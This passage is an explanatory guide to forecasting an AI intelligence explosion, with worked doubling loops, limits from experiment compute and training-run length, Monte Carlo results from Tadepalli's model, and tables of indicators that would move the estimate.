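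Trammell gives two reasons for the limit. Experiments contain steps that have to wait for earlier ones, so more chips let a laboratory run more experiments at once without finishing any of them sooner. Researchers also have to learn from one another's results and avoid repeating one another's work. Fred Brooks, who managed the development of a large IBM operating system, pointed out in 1975 that the number of possible links between people grows with the square of the team's size. Ten people have 45 possible links, a thousand have about 500,000, and 20 million have about 200 trillion.

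AI systems that do research should be easier to coordinate than human researchers. Copies of a model start with the same knowledge and can share code and records without spending months getting up to speed, and Trammell expects a large one-time gain when they replace human teams. But copies tend to make the same mistakes. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Today's models think much more alike than people do, though developers could in time train them to differ more than people do.

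He has no estimate of how quickly parallelization technology improves, and writes that researchers have barely studied it. He proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and the same amount of time. The size at which extra agents stop helping would be the current limit, and repeating the test with better coordination software would show how fast that limit moves. The time must be fixed because the problem gets harder the longer the agents work, as the easy improvements run out. Because a small model trains in minutes, researchers would learn more from the test about coordination than about research in which every team has to wait months for a result.

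## Combine the estimates in a worked forecast

A forecaster can't simply multiply the separate estimates together, because the tightest limit can make the others irrelevant. If a shortage of experiment compute keeps research from going more than twice as fast, for example, it hardly matters how short a training run could be. All the estimates have to go into one loop:

1. Fix the definition of an explosion.
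2. Decide what stays constant, such as the stock of chips, the human staff or the budget.
3. Enter the estimates, which are the time the first doubling of software takes, the returns to research effort r, and any ceiling on speed or floor on generation time.
4. Run the loop one doubling at a time.
5. Change one assumption and run it again.

### What counts as an explosion

Writers on this subject rarely use the same terms. Cunningham (2026) surveyed the literature in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* and found that most terms appear only once. "Recursive self-improvement" can refer to any feedback from AI to AI research, according to METR (2026), though some people reserve it for super-exponential growth or for AI that works without humans. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls growth an intelligence explosion only if capabilities reach infinity at a finite date. It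 mostly studies a weaker condition, self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI keeps speeding up its own progress with no growth in human staff or compute. Chan and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" to mean an acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less.

A single curve can meet one of these definitions and fail another. Suppose software doubles every six months until machines take over the research and immediately make it five times as fast. With r = 0.8, software becomes 70 times as good in the following year, which is slightly more than three years of progress at the old pace. Yet each doubling takes longer than the last, so the acceleration doesn't sustain itself. Forethought gives a 60 per cent chance that a software intelligence explosion would fit more than three years of progress into one, and a jump like this would meet that threshold. With r = 1.07 and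 no jump, the acceleration does sustain itself, but the pace of progress takes seven and a half years to triple.

### A loop with two limits

The example below tests whether software progress can keep accelerating with a fixed stock of chips. It assumes that machines do all the research, no effort is duplicated, and software that is twice as good lets the same chips do twice as much research. The first doubling takes six months. This is a fourfold gain a year, between the threefold and tenfold annual gains in published estimates of training efficiency. Each later doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

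| r | Length of the first five doublings, in months | Software after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 6, 7.1, 8.5, 10.1, 12.0 | 3.6× | 9.5× | 21× |
| 1 | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 4× | 16× | 64× |
| 1.07 | 6, 5.7, 5.5, 5.2, 5.0 | 4.1× | 20× | 113× |
| 1.5 | 6, 4.8, 3.8, 3.0, 2.4 | 4.9× | 190× | infinite |

At r = 1.5 the model reaches infinity after 2.4 years, and at r = 1.07 after 11.3 years.

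Limited experiment compute may put a ceiling on research speed. If researchers can substitute for experiment compute no more easily than labour substitutes for capital in manufacturing, research can go at most 5.7 times as fast as at the start. In the simplest version, research speeds up in step with software until it reaches that ceiling, then stays there. At r = 1.5 this happens after 13 months. Ideas keep getting harder to find, so doublings then start to take longer. The first five take 6, 4.8, 4.1, 6.0 and 9.6 months. After three years software is 43 times as good as at the start, compared with 64 times if it had kept doubling every six months.

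The second limit is that each round takes at least three months, about the length of a large training run. If each round doubles the software once and there is no ceiling, the loop at r = 1.5 reaches this minimum with its fourth doubling, which ends after 17.5 months. From then on, software improves 16-fold a year.

| r | Software after 3 years, no limits | Floor only | Ceiling only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
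| 0.8 | 21× | 21× | 13× | 13× |
| 1.07 | 113× | 113× | 22× | 22× |
| 1.5 | infinite | 1,100× | 43× | 43× |

In every row, the ceiling takes effect before the floor does, and once it is in place, no doubling is short enough for the floor to matter. At r = 1.07, the floor wouldn't matter for almost six years even without the ceiling.

Which limit takes effect first depends on the height of the ceiling. At r = 1.5, the floor would take effect first if the ceiling were above about 16, which corresponds to an elasticity of substitution σ of 0.8 when labour and compute have equal weights. Davidson thinks σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1. If he is right, a forecaster should worry more about the length of training runs than about experiments. The manufacturing figure implies the opposite.

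Assuming that the ceiling has no effect until research reaches it also favors an explosion. In the production function behind the figure of 5.7, extra researchers become less useful from the beginning. Doubling their number at the start makes research only 1.38 times as fast, while at r = 1.5 the second doubling of software takes 1.59 times as much research as the first. Growth therefore slows from the first doubling, and there is no explosion. Davidson's rising ceiling corrects the forecast in the opposite direction, since it never limits research if it rises as fast as software improves.

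Varying one assumption at a time also shows which ones matter most. With both limits in place, raising r from 0.8 to 1.5 roughly triples the three-year result. With r at 1.5, removing the ceiling multiplies that result by more than 25. The length of the first doubling sets the dates but not the shape of the curve. If the first doubling took 12 months instead of six, every date in the version without limits would be twice as far away.

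### Tadepalli's two conditions

Machines don't yet do all the research. Tadepalli models a company with a fixed number of people and chips, where AI gradually takes over tasks. In this model, AI can become more capable, which means it can do a larger share of the research, or more efficient, which means each chip gets more done on the tasks AI can already do. A software intelligence explosion requires both to improve fast enough, and extra progress in one can't make up for too little in the other.

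If only efficiency improves, people become the bottleneck, as in Amdahl's law. Tadepalli sets σ, here the elasticity of substitution between research tasks, at 0.61. At that value, if half the work still needs people, even unlimited AI labour can make research at most about six times as fast as it would be with people alone. If a tenth of the work needs people, the limit is about 370 times.

If only capability improves, the company runs short of AI labour. Suppose it has 1,000 researchers and enough chips to do the work of another 9,000. Even if AI can do every task, total research can't exceed ten times what the humans could do alone, because the same chips have to be divided among more tasks. More efficient software raises that limit by letting the same chips do the work of more researchers.

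Tadepalli measures each kind of improvement by a return, which has to exceed 1. The efficiency return is his estimate of r, 1.07.

The capability return needs more steps, because he has to convert METR's time horizons into a share of research work. From the times people took on METR's tasks, he estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates 60 per cent of the work still left to people. In his formula this is an exponent of 1.31. He multiplies it by the growth rate of the horizon, 1.93 a year in logarithms, and by the 46 per cent of that growth he attributes to software. He then divides by the growth of research staff, 0.86 a year, and by 1 − σ:

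(1.31 × 1.93 × 0.46) / (0.86 × 0.39) ≈ 3.5

His own figure, from unrounded inputs, is 3.45. Each doubling of cumulative research therefore makes AI 2.1 times as efficient and raises the limit set by human tasks about 11-fold. This leaves a wide margin for capability but almost none for efficiency.

To allow for uncertainty, Tadepalli drew 200,000 random combinations of the six inputs from ranges based on published evidence.

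| Result | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both returns above 1, so an explosion occurs | 49% |
| Only the capability return above 1 | 37% |
| Only the efficiency return above 1 | 7% |
| Neither above 1 | 7% |

Each return has a median above 1, but the lower of the two in each draw has a median of 0.99. Tadepalli regards the difference between 0.99 and 1.07 as meaningless because the data are so noisy. He is more confident that efficiency is the likelier obstacle, since it gives the lower return in 80 per cent of draws. The growth rate of efficiency is also the largest unknown. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth produces an explosion, while 85 per cent of those in the fastest fifth do.

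The estimate of 3.45 for the capability return is uncertain because its exponent comes from just 15 tasks that took people more than four hours, and none took longer than 18.5 hours. METR now puts the best public models' horizon at up to 27 hours on its new tasks, so Tadepalli's curve has no data in the range that matters most. Fitting the curve to all tasks over an hour instead lowers the exponent to 0.52 and the capability return to about 1.4. That is still above 1, so his conclusion about efficiency holds.

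A more serious gap is that the model omits experiment compute. The chips only run AI researchers, who never have to wait for results. Tadepalli mentions another measure of research, which grows by 1.15 a year because it includes experiment compute. Dividing his efficiency growth of 0.92 a year by 1.15 gives an efficiency return of 0.8, the slowing case in the example above. An omission in the other direction is an explosion driven by superhuman judgement, because he treats AI that chooses research directions better than any person as merely more efficient.

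### Ten times the pace in a year and a half

Chan and colleagues start where Tadepalli stops, with AI research already fully automated. They project that AI progress would become ten times as fast within about 1.5 years, so that a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. The calculation is a version of the loop above:

1. They average Ho and Whitfill's estimates for three branches of AI, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01 in Jones's equation, and so an r of about 1.39.
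2. Each doubling of software multiplies its growth rate by 2^(λ − β) = 2^0.39 = 1.31, so each doubling takes 76 per cent as long as the last.
3. A tenfold growth rate takes log₂(10) / 0.39 = 8.5 doublings.
4. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, from estimates of recent progress in training efficiency. Nine doublings, rounding up, take 17 months.

The projection assumes that r stays at this level and that neither compute nor data limits progress. It also uses an unusually high λ of 1.40, which means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, as if they helped one another more than they duplicated one another's work. Economists usually assume that λ is at most 1, and the Stockfish data gave 0.39. The table changes only λ and keeps Chan and colleagues' values for r and the first doubling.

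| λ | Each doubling compared with the last | Improvement in software before the pace is tenfold | Time until the pace is tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 0.76 | 370× | 17 months |
| 1 | 0.82 | 3,900× | 23 months |
| 0.6 | 0.89 | 960,000× | 37 months |
| 0.39 | 0.93 | 1.6 billion× | 56 months |

With the same r, progress could therefore reach a tenfold pace in a year and a half or in nearly five years. The slower cases are also less likely to reach that pace, because r has to stay above 1 over a far larger improvement.

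Either of the two limits would stop the projection early. If research can speed up by a factor of at most 5.7, progress can't become ten times as fast. With a three-month floor, the loop would have to stop accelerating at its third doubling, which the projection puts at 2.6 months. At a tenfold pace, software would double every two weeks, which is possible only if most of the gains come without a new full training run. Chan and colleagues also warn that r may be lower on fixed hardware than in the years their estimate is based on.

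### A threshold for today's systems

Tadepalli and Chan and colleagues ask what automation would lead to. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, first released in July 2026, asks whether the loop already sustains itself. The economists multiply three responses, which together make one trip round the loop:

- how much algorithmic efficiency rises when research effort rises
- how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable
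- how much more capable AI becomes when algorithmic efficiency rises

They measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so the first response is ln 3 / ln 3 = 1. For the third, each doubling of effective compute adds about 4.5 points, which is 6.5 points per unit in natural logarithms. One extra point has to lead to at least one more, so the middle response must be above

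1 / 6.5 = 0.15

Each point must therefore raise research effort by about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have needed to make Anthropic's research 15 per cent more productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. If AI made researchers four times as productive over those 16 points, as Anthropic's staff estimated, each point added 9 per cent, and the economists think even that is too high.

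The gap between 9 and 15 per cent is less reassuring than it looks, because the 9 per cent is an average over almost two years and could hide a recent rise. If the first eight points had added nothing, each of the last eight would have raised productivity by 19 per cent, which is above the threshold. The threshold also depends on the estimate of algorithmic progress. If efficiency rises tenfold a year, which is Ho's best guess, and research effort still triples, the first response is 2.1 and the threshold drops to 7 per cent. But research effort may also be growing faster than the economists assume, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute going to coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort now grows fivefold a year while efficiency only triples, the threshold is 23 per cent.

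In METR's summary, two of the economists call the calibration very loose and a first draft. They don't find the evidence for any one bottleneck overwhelming, so they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### When hardware joins the loop

The forecast so far assumes a fixed stock of chips. Letting it grow adds two feedback loops. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) studies them together. In the technological loop, better software speeds up research on chips, and better chips speed up research on software. In the economic loop, more capable AI raises output, and some of that output funds more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

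Two fields can accelerate together even if each would slow down alone. Suppose a 1 per cent improvement in software raises yearly software progress by 0.8 per cent. That is less than 1 per cent, so percentage growth slows. Suppose the same is true of hardware, and that a 1 per cent improvement in either field also raises yearly progress in the other by 0.3 per cent. When both improve by 1 per cent, yearly progress in each rises by 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1 per cent, so percentage growth speeds up.

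In a simple simulation based on trends in AI, Davidson and colleagues assume that software research is fully automated and research in other sectors only 5 per cent automated. The model reaches a singularity within six years. This result shows how strong the feedback is, but it is not a forecast of when anything becomes infinite, because Ord's point about generation times applies to chips too.

Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the odds that each loop could sustain acceleration by itself at roughly 50 per cent for software, 65 per cent for chip technology and 80 per cent for producing more chips. These estimates share assumptions, such as AI being able to replace researchers and engineers, so a mistake in one assumption would affect all three. It would therefore be wrong to multiply the chances of failure (0.5 × 0.35 × 0.2) and conclude that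 at least one loop has a 96.5 per cent chance of succeeding. The loops with the best odds are also the slowest, because they need new designs, factories and power stations.

The economic loop depends on people continuing to pay for and accept data centres. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a report that local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. It also notes that AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year, but that outside investment funds much of their expansion. For now, the loop therefore depends partly on how much investors expect AI to earn.

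### Errors in combining estimates

The easiest mistake is to count hardware growth twice. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* reports that training compute has grown 4.5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, so effective compute has grown 13.5-fold a year. A forecaster who uses 13.5 as the rate of software progress and then adds hardware growth counts the 4.5 twice. Using 13.5 is also wrong in a forecast that holds the chips fixed, because it still includes hardware growth. Software that improves threefold a year doubles every 7.6 months, but using 13.5 shortens this to 3.2 months. At r = 1.5, the mistake moves the point of infinity from about three years away to 15 months.

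Another mistake is to read a share of simulated draws as a probability. Tadepalli warns against doing this with his 49 per cent, because the draws come from ranges that he chose to span the published evidence. For example, his central estimate of efficiency growth averages four sources, with half the weight on the price of running open models and a sixth on each of the others. If all four counted equally, the efficiency return would be 0.92 instead of 1.07. If he dropped the lowest source, which leaves out gains that depend on scale, it would be 1.26. No measurement determines these weights, and the share of draws that explode would change with them.

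Even a true probability may cover only one step towards an intelligence explosion. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, predicted in May 2026 that there was a 60 per cent chance of an AI system able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. Someone who also gives a 50 per cent chance that such a system would set off an explosion should multiply the two and put the chance of the whole sequence at 30 per cent. Using either number alone would overstate the chance of an explosion.

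Constant returns simplify the calculation but are unlikely in practice. Suppose r starts at 1.5 but falls steadily to zero as software approaches a limit 11 orders of magnitude away, the middle of Davidson and Houlden's range. In the version of the example without other limits, the model no longer reaches infinity after 2.4 years, as it did with constant returns. Instead, doublings get shorter for nearly three years, until software is about 4,600 times as good and a doubling takes about five weeks. After that, doublings lengthen and progress eventually ends, though those few years would still be extraordinary.

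A temporary speed-up can look like a self-sustaining one. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes "growth spurts", in which AI improves only one part of the process. Suppose training a model requires two procedures that use equal amounts of compute, and AI makes one of them a thousand times as efficient. The total compute required falls by only about half. Progress may well accelerate while AI is improving the first procedure, but then it stalls unless AI can improve the second one too. Some procedures also have a natural maximum. If a program already runs at half of a chip's theoretical speed, further research can at most double its speed on that chip.

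The acceleration could also be narrow, with AI improving quickly at the measurable tasks that improve algorithms but more slowly at work where success is hard to check. The feedback loop depends only on those measurable tasks, so algorithmic efficiency could explode while much of the economy grows at an ordinary pace.

### Observations that should move the estimate

The growth curve gives little early warning. In the example, software is 3.6 to 4.9 times as good after a year for values of r from 0.8 to 1.5, and measurement error could easily hide that difference. The inputs to the loop are more informative.

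| What to measure | Makes an explosion more likely | Makes it less likely |
|---|---|---|
| Compute needed to run AI at a fixed level of performance | halves in well under 10 months while research staff grows 2.4-fold a year | halves more slowly than that |
| Research effort gained per point on the capabilities index | above 15 per cent for several models in a row | stays near 9 per cent |
| Ideas from small experiments, tried at full size | keep most of their benefit | lose most of it |
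| Algorithmic progress at a company whose compute stops growing | continues at the same pace | slows with the compute |
| Time from one system to the successor it helped to build | falls well below three months | stays the same as models improve |
| Research that still needs people | keeps shrinking as time horizons grow | settles at a fixed share |

The ten months in the first row is the break-even point for Tadepalli's efficiency return. That return is the most likely obstacle in his model, so the first row should change a forecast the most. The 15 per cent in the second row should change whenever better estimates of algorithmic progress or research effort become available.

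Only the AI companies can supply most of these figures. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* asks them to publish the training compute of models released since 2024, and how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and running AI agents. The economists found no data on how much companies spend on running agents. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making such reports compulsory, because companies use their newest systems internally first, so outsiders might not notice that an acceleration had begun.
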